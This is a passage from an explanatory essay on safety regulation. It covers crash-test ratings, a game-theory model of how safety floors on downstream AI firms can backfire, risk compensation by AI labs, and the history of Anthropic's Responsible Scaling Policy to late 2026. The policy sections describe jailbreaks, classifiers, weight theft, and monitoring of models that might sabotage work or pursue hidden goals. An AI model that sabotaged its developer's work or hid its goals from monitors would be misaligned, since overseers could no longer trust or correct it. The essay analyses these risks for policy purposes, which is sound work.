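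### What the narrow test gained and what the delay cost

The driver-side test probably saved lives. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) compared drivers in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, adjusting for vehicle type and weight and for differences between drivers. Compared with drivers of poor-rated vehicles, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 percent less likely to die, those in acceptable-rated vehicles 11 percent, and those in marginal-rated vehicles 5 percent. These figures cover all frontal crashes because federal records don't identify small overlap crashes. The benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger.

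Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, turned the ratings into a number of lives with this formula:

lives saved in a year = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

F is the number of deaths that year, and E is the proportion by which the death rate is lower in good-rated vehicles than in all others. G is the share of rated vehicles on the road that have a good rating, and G₀ is that share at the start. If there were 1,000 deaths, E was 20 percent and the share had risen from 10 to 60 percent, the formula would give 114 lives saved.

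By this method, the driver-side test had saved 3,592 lives by the end of 2024, and the passenger-side test, which started five years later, had saved 185. The larger figure is probably too high because its E, 20 percent for belted people and 25 percent for unbelted people, isn't adjusted for drivers' ages or vehicles' weights. If the three lower ratings were equally common, the adjusted results from Teoh and Monfort would imply an E of about 7 percent, and the driver-side test would have saved roughly a third as many people. All these researchers work for the institute whose tests they evaluated.

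Waiting until 2017 to rate the passenger's side probably did less harm. More than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. A 12 percent reduction would have saved about 190 of them a year if every car on the road had gone from poor to good on that side and passengers had benefited as much as drivers. The actual loss was far lower because most cars were older than the test and some newer ones already protected both sides.

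The driver-side test was therefore much better than no test. It is less clear whether IIHS should have announced in 2012 when it would start testing the passenger's side. Testing both sides immediately might have slowed work on the driver's side while engineers were still learning how to pass. Setting a date a few years ahead would have avoided most of that conflict and let carmakers plan for both sides when they first redesigned their cars.

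The long delay in testing back-seat protection is harder to justify. Schumacher and colleagues credit the original moderate overlap test with saving 24,920 lives between 1999 and 2024. But by the time IIHS began looking at rear-seat deaths, carmakers already had better belts in the front and could have adapted them for the back. IIHS didn't test for them until eight years later. Only about 12 percent of the people in the crashes that Durbin and colleagues studied were in the back, so the delay affected fewer people than a similar one in the front would have. Most of those back-seat passengers were children and adolescents.

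## A model of AI firms when only one of them must meet a safety floor

An AI product usually passes through at least two companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and another company adapts it for hospitals, law firms or banks. If a safety rule applies only to the company adapting the model, the developer may leave more of the safety work to it.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this response in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* using game theory, a way of working out what each party will do if it expects the others to act in their own interest. They found that a weak rule on the adapting company alone can make the finished product less safe than no rule. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer compares the problem to food inspection. If restaurants have to inspect every ingredient and their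 suppliers have no duties, the suppliers can relax their quality control.

### How the game works

The simplest version has one developer and one adapting company, the specialist. Safety is a single number that starts at zero. The regulator first announces any minimum levels. The developer then raises safety to β₀, and the specialist raises it further to β₁ and sells the product. A safer product earns more, and the two companies split the revenue. Their payoffs are

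developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. As in the multitask model, the squared terms make each additional unit cost more than the last. Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

The way to solve such a game is to start with the last move. With no rule, the specialist adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁ to whatever safety the developer has provided. If the finished product must also reach a floor f, the specialist's best response is

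β₁ = the larger of f and β₀ + (1 − δ)r/2c₁

It walks away if meeting the floor would lose it money, which happens when β₀ is less than f − √((1 − δ)rf/c₁).

The developer can predict all this, and only two levels of investment are worth its considering. One is δr/2c₀, its best choice when there are no floors. The other is the least it can do while meeting its own floor, g, and keeping the specialist in business:

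β₀ = the larger of g and f − √((1 − δ)rf/c₁)

The developer picks the more profitable of these two levels, excluding any that breaks its own safety floor or makes the specialist drop out. If neither is profitable, the developer drops out.

### A weak floor on the specialist

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a payoff of 0.1875.

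The developer has a good reason not to invest less in safety. The specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety however much the developer has invested, so any cut by the developer lowers the product's final safety and therefore its revenue. If the developer invested nothing, final safety would be 0.25 and the developer's payoff would fall to 0.125.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the companies already achieve. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to provide all the safety needed to reach 0.49. The developer then gets half the revenue at no cost, so its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The specialist also earns 0.245 but spends 0.2401, leaving it 0.0049, which is just enough to make taking part better than walking away. The product complies with the law, but its final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

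The developer gains from doing nothing when half of f is more than 0.1875, so when the floor is above 0.375. At or below that level, it carries on as before and the rule has no effect. At 0.5 or above, the product is at least as safe as it would have been without the rule. The rule therefore makes the product less safe when the floor is between 0.375 and 0.5. Safety falls most when the floor is just above 0.375, by almost a quarter.

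This is displacement, but it works differently from the multitask model, where a company cuts one kind of safety work because a rule has made that work more expensive. Here the developer's costs don't change. It free-rides, cutting back because the law guarantees that the specialist will do more. With a floor of 0.4, the specialist does 0.15 more than without the rule and the developer does 0.25 less, so leakage is 167 percent.

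The specialist's floor is a compensatory standard, since it applies to the sum of the two companies' work. In the model, a unit of safety counts the same whichever company provides it. But Laufer points out that a real specialist can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the developer's AI model, so a product that reaches 0.49 through the specialist's work alone may be more dangerous than one that both companies worked to make safe.

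### Stronger floors, and floors on both companies

A floor above 0.5 on the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the developer invests less than it would with no rule until the floor reaches about 0.93. At 0.6, for example, the specialist can't afford to do all the safety work, so the developer invests 0.05 to keep it in business. A regulator who looked only at finished products would see the improvement and miss the drop in the developer's effort.

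The table applies the formulas to several rules, again with an equal split.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist at least 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Specialist at least 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Specialist at least 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer at least 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
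| Developer at least 0.5, specialist at least 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor on the developer alone doesn't backfire, because the specialist still adds its usual 0.25. But meeting the floor lowers the developer's payoff.

With floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without a rule. No other levels of investment would give them a larger combined payoff. They can't reach this result by themselves. If the developer invested 0.5 on a promise that the specialist would add another 0.5, the specialist would do better to add only 0.25, raising its own payoff from 0.25 to 0.3125. The developer's payoff would then be 0.125, less than it gets by ignoring the promise, so it wouldn't invest 0.5. The law makes the promise believable, so Laufer and colleagues call it a commitment device. They suggest this may help explain why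 some companies ask for regulation.

The table also suggests a less flattering explanation. A developer earns 0.25 when both companies have floors and 0.41 when only the specialist has to reach 1, though final safety is the same. The developer earns more under the specialist-only rule because it can invest just enough to keep the specialist from leaving, and the specialist makes no profit. If a developer campaigns for safety rules, it matters whether the rules would apply to itself or only to the companies that buy from it.

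Regulators can also set the floor too high. In this example, if the floor is above 2, no amount of investment by the developer makes the product profitable for both companies, so they abandon it.

### How general the result is

Laufer and his co-authors proved that in this version of the game, some floor on the specialist backfires for any positive costs and revenue, as long as each company gets a share of the revenue. This happens because, if the floor is a tiny amount, ε, below the unregulated level of safety, the developer loses only δrε in revenue by switching to the least it can do, while saving a substantial part of what it was spending on safety. For a small enough ε, the saving is always larger than the loss.

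The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer gets a larger share of the revenue. With the other numbers still at 1, unregulated safety is 0.5 however the companies split the revenue. If the developer gets 20 percent, floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. If it gets 80 percent, the range starts at about 0.30, because the developer does more of the safety work without regulation and so has more to withdraw.

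The companies might also renegotiate how they split revenue once they know the rule. Laufer and colleagues consider a case where they choose the split that maximises their combined payoff. With a floor of 0.49 on the specialist, the developer takes about 88 percent of the revenue and invests 0.245. The specialist adds another 0.245, which brings safety to 0.49, and makes no profit. Bargaining removes nearly all the developer's free-riding in this case, but the rule still backfires because final safety is slightly lower than it would be without the rule. In simulations of nearly 50,000 games, some rules backfired under each of three standard theories of how the companies might bargain.

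A fuller version of the game lets each company spend on performance as well as safety. If a company adds p units of performance and s units of safety, its cost is

ap² + bs² + 2mps

The number m works like k in the multitask model, so a positive m means that work on performance makes safety more expensive. Revenue is now r₁ for each unit of performance and r₂ for each unit of safety. Laufer and colleagues proved that some floor on the specialist backfires if, for both companies,

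m is less than the smallest of √(ab), ar₂/r₁ and br₁/r₂

This condition ensures that the market alone leads each company to invest in both performance and safety. If a and b are 1 and customers pay equally for both, m has to be below 1. If customers pay ten times as much for performance, m has to be below 0.1. Above that limit, the companies may put everything into performance, which leaves no safety work for a floor to reduce. A developer that then leaves safety to the specialist may be neglecting it, but isn't reducing its effort.

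The result about floors on both companies also carries over. Setting each floor slightly above the level that company would have chosen raises safety and both payoffs, as long as m is within the same limit and not too strongly negative. When improving either safety or performance also strongly improves the other, the market already rewards work on both, and the companies may gain nothing from a requirement to do more.

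Revenue from performance can make it easier for the developer to free-ride on the specialist's safety investment. Suppose a, b and both revenue rates are 1, m is zero and the companies split the revenue equally. The specialist earns 0.1875 from performance, which it can spend on meeting the safety floor. The developer can therefore invest nothing in safety until the floor reaches 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the simpler game. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 still backfire.

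One developer can also affect many products at once. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with three specialists, in healthcare, law and finance. When all three specialists had to meet the same safety floor, safety fell in all three. Adding a floor for the developer prevented the decline.

### Limits of the model

The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026 as *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026). The journal version states that its numbers are illustrations and that its findings are not observations about current AI policy. The theorems prove that harmful floors exist, but not that any legislature has chosen one. Yildirim (2026) explains that the problem lies with rules that target only downstream companies, but the article's headline, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers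 Claim*, leaves this out. In the model, a weak rule on the developer alone never backfires, and a very weak rule on the specialist has no effect.

The most important assumption is that safety earns revenue. This is plausible for software that summarises doctors' notes, because a hospital will pay more for a product that makes fewer mistakes. It is much less plausible for safeguards that stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, since most of the people they protect are not customers. If customers pay nothing for such safeguards, and companies expect no lawsuits or bad press without them, companies will invest nothing in them without regulation, so even a weak floor can only help. The model is therefore a better guide to ordinary product reliability than to the catastrophic risks that worry many supporters of AI regulation.

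Competition could also change the result. With a floor of 0.49, the developer in the example leaves its customer a payoff of 0.0049. A rival that still invested 0.25 could offer the same customer 0.1875 on the same terms and would presumably win the business. Laufer and his co-authors leave games with several competing developers or specialists for later work. Their result seems most relevant where a specialist has few models to choose from or can't easily switch.

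The specialist in the game also either complies perfectly or leaves the market. If it could fake a test result, the product might lose the developer's safety work without gaining the specialist's. The specialist can also only add to the safety it receives, whereas researchers have found that fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an AI model to a particular use, can weaken the model's safeguards. Finally, the developer in the game learns the rule before it invests. A real developer may not learn of a law until it has finished a model, and it can then cut back only on updates and later models.

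Nobody has yet tested the prediction with data from AI companies. A good test would track developers' safety spending before and after a rule that binds only their customers, and compare it with spending by developers whose customers face no such rule. Gibson used a similar comparison to study air pollution. For AI, researchers would first need a way to measure a developer's safety effort, which is harder to observe than air pollution.

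### When outside safety work leads a lab to take more risk

A developer can also respond to someone else's safety work by building or releasing something more dangerous. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, separates this from the case where a company cuts its own safety work, and models it with a single AI lab that does no safety work at all. Researchers outside the lab do an amount S. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe that kills everyone or is safe, and the lab's expected payoff is

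e^(−C/S) × (C + v)

The first term is the probability of survival, which rises with safety work and falls with capability. The second is the value of survival to the lab, where v is the value of life without the AI and catastrophe has a value of zero.

The lab raises C until the proportional gain from a little more capability, 1/(C + v), equals the proportional loss in the chance of survival, 1/S. It therefore chooses C = S − v, or does not deploy if S is less than v. If v is zero, the chance of survival is always 37 percent, because the lab uses every improvement in safety to deploy more capability. If v is positive, raising S beyond v makes survival less likely.

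In the table, v is 1. The last two columns show what happens if C cannot exceed 3, or if the lab keeps C at 1 whatever safety researchers do.

| Outside safety work (S) | C the lab chooses | Chance of survival | With C limited to 3 | With C kept at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 86% | 95% |

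The bleak result in the third column depends on the lab always having something to gain from more capability. Trammell thinks a limit to these gains is more realistic, in which case safety work first lowers the chance of survival and later raises it. Aviation seems to have followed this path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Once flying was safe enough to become common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

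Safety work is likely to do more harm than good only if two conditions hold. The lab must prefer life without the AI to catastrophe, and fear of catastrophe must be keeping the AI's capability far below the level the lab would otherwise choose. Trammell expects that the second condition often fails and that risk compensation is usually only partial. Labs also take time to respond, and the safety work reduces risk until they do.

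One reader replied that AI companies were not holding back much, and might never do so. If companies are not holding back, safety work cannot lead them to hold back less, so its effect is simply good. The reader also argued that much safety research helps companies agree on how dangerous their systems are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic company will press ahead. Trammell accepted that companies showed little restraint in 2024, but thought this could change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

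There has since been at least one clear case of restraint, though the company didn't choose it. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone. In a case like this, better safeguards could lead to wider release only if they also satisfied the government.

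Another reader doubted that a lab and its critics want different things, suggesting that both would accept some risk for the benefits of AI and mainly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell replied that the argument still holds if the lab underestimates the danger by a constant proportion. For example, a lab that thinks there has always been twice as much safety work as there really has takes more risk at every level of S, but the direction of the effect stays the same. Compensation gets worse if the lab overestimates how much each new piece of safety work achieves.

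The two models also call for different remedies. A floor on the developer stops it from leaving safety work to its customers, but it doesn't stop a lab from using safer methods to justify a more dangerous system. To address that, Trammell suggests combining safety work with a limit on capability, or testing models for dangerous abilities so that a lab which underestimates the risk can correct its view. If the tests find less danger than the lab expected, though, they could also encourage it to go further.

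## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Trammell's remedies are to test models for dangerous abilities and to limit how capable they become. Anthropic adopted a version of both in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would test its models and stop training or releasing them if its safeguards fell behind. This was the first safety framework, meaning an AI company's published policy on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The dimensions here are the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A user could make a biological weapon with its help, a thief could copy it, or the model could sabotage its developer's work.

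In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to stop and replaced fixed safeguards for future models with a judgment about overall risk. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the change, argued that the old rules had led the company to misdirect some of its safety work.

### Thresholds and safety levels

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers specified safeguards once a model reaches it. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. A model that reached it needed a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what safeguards more capable models would need.

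Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund trace an exception to this commitment through the policy's versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

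ASL-3 set two separate minimum requirements, a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft, so excellent security could not make up for a model that anyone could persuade to help with a weapon. But the thresholds also gave Anthropic the same incentive as the chemical company with forty-nine tonnes of chlorine. Anthropic could avoid an expensive duty by keeping a model below a threshold, or by judging that the model was below it.

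### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. It had not established that any model had crossed the threshold for weapons, but it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low.

The deployment standard was mainly a defence against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. Anthropic trained classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. Before Anthropic could offer a model to the general public, the safeguards had to withstand testers' determined attempts to defeat them. Anthropic's policy page (2026) also describes plans for slower checks on finished answers, a procedure for fixing new jailbreaks quickly, and looser limits for customers it has vetted.

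The security standard protected model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic planned to require more than one person to approve access to the weights, to allow only approved software on staff computers, and to plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are large files, so a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft.

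Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025. Until then, the standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. This argument is sensible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3, so the minimum it set was less fixed than it appeared.

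### What Karnofsky saw and what he inferred

Karnofsky published a long personal account of the policy on the day version 3.0 came out. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on this one, and began arguing for the rewrite a month later. He therefore knew unusually well how the old policy worked, but he also had a reason to stress its faults.

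He says that without the policy, Anthropic would not have protected its models as well against jailbreaks seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy, but he saw how it worked inside the company. Strong protection required help from departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners selling the models had to run the same checks. A public goal, with a named officer responsible for it, got these groups to cooperate. Publishing a report on the safeguards also helped, because when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

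Karnofsky is less sure that all this effort was worth it. A somewhat weaker defence on a wider range of subjects might have reduced risk more.

On security, he saw Anthropic concentrate on a few measures, especially the limits on outgoing data. He worries that the company may therefore have invested too little in the many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack, though he does not present this as a finding. He takes some of the blame because he had pressed for a focus on model weights. His account is more credible because it includes an admission that reflects badly on him.

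Even so, Karnofsky's account does not show displacement. He also reports that ASL-3 made Anthropic build up its security work faster. Suppose a company has 20 security engineers, 4 of them protecting model weights. A new rule leads it to hire 20 more and raise the number protecting weights to 20. General security grows from 16 engineers to 20, though its share of the team falls from 80 to 50 percent. The company might still have been safer with 25 people on general security, which is the kind of underinvestment Karnofsky describes, but neither kind of security got worse. Staffing and spending figures from before and after ASL-3 would show whether Anthropic resembled this company, but Karnofsky gives none.

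Karnofsky also describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the next dangerous abilities, or that safeguards for them were on track. People at Anthropic understood the next levels to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to achieve that within about two years without pausing development or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model had one of these abilities could therefore have badly damaged the company. He felt this pressure himself, but he doesn't think it led Anthropic to any unreasonable judgment.

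Behn and colleagues could detect German banks underestimating risk because a second bank had assessed the same borrower. Nobody has a similar comparison for Anthropic's models. The company's record is at least consistent with the pressure to underestimate risk depending on how burdensome the resulting requirements are. ASL-3 was manageable, and Anthropic adopted it without proof that it was necessary. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0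 of the policy removed the threshold.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table summarises the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
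| Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing scarce experts in developing new kinds | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
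| Opportunities to sabotage high-stakes work | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test models' behaviour, improve the search for jailbreaks and report on the results | Make a strong argument that state-backed users, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

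Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage. It makes no such prediction for new kinds of weapons or automated research, where the recommended safeguards are hardest to achieve and include security strong enough to resist many state-backed thieves. RAND, a research organisation, has called the next level of security above that "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main reason for the split is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This amounts to claiming that leakage from a unilateral pause could exceed 100 percent, as with the hypothetical carbon price that moved electricity generation to dirtier plants abroad. Anthropic does not estimate how much rivals would speed up or how much more dangerous their models would be, and it concedes that the situation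 "has not yet arisen".

An appendix on competitors restores some of the old commitment. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon follow, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, delaying development if necessary. If a single rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development.

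None of these clauses covers a close race with a rival whose safeguards are weaker. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says this is the most likely case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that situation, but it has not promised to. Williams and Freund say the old policy began with strong future safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if others did less, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if others do more.

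### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

The old policy based safeguards on what would make a danger small. Karnofsky thinks goals motivate work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and the new Frontier Safety Roadmap follows that idea. It lists public goals with dates. Anthropic grades its own progress on them but says they are not hard commitments. One goal was to improve security in many areas by July 2027, which would address the gap that worried Karnofsky.

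One of the roadmap's harder goals was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people who discover them. Anthropic reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The method concerns classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, where ASL-3 had already concentrated the company's effort. This one success doesn't show that the roadmap is failing to broaden the work, but progress on general security will be the test of Karnofsky's argument.

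The other new documents are risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover all its public models and some that only its staff use. Each report assesses every listed danger, then the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

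Anthropic can weaken a safeguard described in a risk report, but it has to track and report any noteworthy change. It also says it will try hard to prevent lasting changes that significantly increase risk. The reporting requirement is relevant to displacement because if Anthropic moves effort away from one danger, it has to leave a public record of what it gave up. However, Anthropic decides which changes are noteworthy and can redact parts of the reports.

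Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and contains redactions so large that readers can't judge its conclusions. It must also get one when the trust requests it, though that review may be private. Anthropic had sought outside reviews before it declared the threshold met. A model crosses the threshold if it can do the work of all Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. If normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubled progress multiplies it by 81, because two years of growth happen in one.

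Anthropic reported in August 2026 that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR saw the full version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known the figure was so close to two. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. It also thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

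The definition of this threshold has also changed. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to the speed of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, released in July, it added that the threshold would not be met if other factors slowed research by as much as AI sped it up. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes and admits that the idea has been hard to define. Still, a company that can redefine a threshold while approaching it has more freedom than a carmaker, which can't redefine the crash test its cars must pass.

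The other revisions were smaller. In late April the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in May Anthropic redefined the threshold for new kinds of weapons. Version 3.4 also reduced how many employees must see each full report, from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200.

### Judging risk as a whole

A company that judges its overall risk can put its effort where it reduces that risk most. If another month of work on jailbreaks would barely reduce the danger and a month on ordinary security would reduce it a great deal, the engineers should switch to security. Under fixed safeguards, they may have to keep working on jailbreaks. If Karnofsky is right about Anthropic's security work, being able to switch is an important advantage.

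It also makes the standard more compensatory. For example, the section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on models with goals of their own rests on a series of claims, including that severe hidden problems are very unlikely and that the company's defences would probably stop much of the harm from any that did exist. Suppose a company puts the chance of such a problem at 2 percent and the chance that its monitoring would miss it at 10 percent. The risk of a missed problem is then 0.2 percent. If better monitoring cuts the chance of a miss to 5 percent, the chance of a problem can rise to 4 percent and the risk will still be 0.2 percent. The company could then spend less on training its models to behave well and report the same risk as before.

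That trade is not wrong in principle for a global catastrophe. A disaster that kills millions is as bad whether it begins with a thief, a terrorist or the model itself, so it makes sense to add the risks together, as the EU adds together tonnes of carbon dioxide. But a power station can measure its emissions, while the 2 percent and the 5 percent are guesses. If the monitoring actually misses 20 percent of problems, the company in the example believes its risk is 0.2 percent when it is 0.8 percent. Had it kept the first figure at 2 percent, the same mistake would have left a risk of 0.4 percent. Separate floors limit the damage from such errors because a company can't use an optimistic estimate of one safeguard to justify relaxing another.

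Anthropic has kept one such floor, its ASL-3 protections, which still apply. Williams and Freund emphasise that the rewrite lowered no safeguard already in place. It gave the company more freedom over safeguards it hadn't yet built. So far the rewrite has weakened Anthropic's commitments more than its actual protections, and there is no evidence that the company used it to cut back on anything.

Version 3.0 of the policy also no longer mentions radiological and nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, which earlier versions had listed as under assessment but not as formal categories. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason. The company may still be guarding against these dangers, since other policies cover risks outside this one's scope. But the policy's public goals, which Karnofsky credits with getting busy departments to cooperate, no longer apply to them.

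### The dispute over dropping the promise to pause

Critics objected more to how Anthropic abandoned its old rules than to the new ones. Mowshowitz devoted the first of his two posts, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to what he called broken promises. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the rewrite, conceded to another critic, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, that the first version and many colleagues' statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they now are. He also conceded that this showed poor judgment. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but points out that the policy always allowed for revision.

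The participants in this exchange disagree about what now makes Anthropic do expensive safety work. Hardly any of them wanted the company to keep the old policy simply because it had promised to, and Habryka thought the policy was unworkable and should never have been published. Mowshowitz argues that the threat of having to stop gave the safeguards priority, and that public goals are a weak substitute. In his second post he adds that no step in the new policy blocks a release, and that Anthropic itself decides whether its arguments for safety are strong.

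Karnofsky replies that staff never really treated the old policy as overriding everything else. He thinks most of its force came from everyone at the company knowing that a goal was public and had the leadership's support, which can also be true of a roadmap goal. He also expects the prospect of embarrassment and poor performance reviews to remain a strong incentive. He admits he can't be confident the roadmap will work as well. The record before 2026 can't show whether he is right, because Anthropic met ASL-3 while it had both a public goal and the threat of a pause.

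Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern, that danger may rise gradually over a series of risk reports without any single moment that prompts action, whereas a threshold that halts development can alert people to the danger.

Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research centre GovAI, began with a negative view and became more positive. In their analysis, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They preferred the last option because the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They value the reports on internal models but worry that Anthropic will assess its own work, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency.

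They also suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals. This would fit the problem Karnofsky describes better than a new list of safeguards would, because each area of safety would have a protected budget and the people working in it could still decide how best to use it.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was harsher and called self-regulation a farce. Lovely argued that a company that thinks the race goes better if it takes part can never decide not to race, and that Anthropic should not have made promises it was so likely to break. A change in one policy can't prove the claim about racing, which depends on what Anthropic does when it has a lot to lose by holding back.

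### The threshold and the pause of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold. The statement to investors fits Karnofsky's prediction that honest assessments would become easier once they no longer forced a pause. But it appeared in a prospectus for a share sale, where a company has legal reasons to disclose its risks, so the new policy may not fully explain it.

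Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold triggers the security research, activity logs and other work in the last row of the table, but no automatic delay. Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models later that month so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Unlike the withdrawal in June, this was the company's own choice. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its latest policy on 2 December, so no new rule had required the pause.

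The pause is evidence against the view that Anthropic would never hold back without a binding promise, but it is narrower than the pause in the old policy, which covered training as well as release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still rejects stopping AI development but argues for slowing it. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but by early December the pause was only days old.

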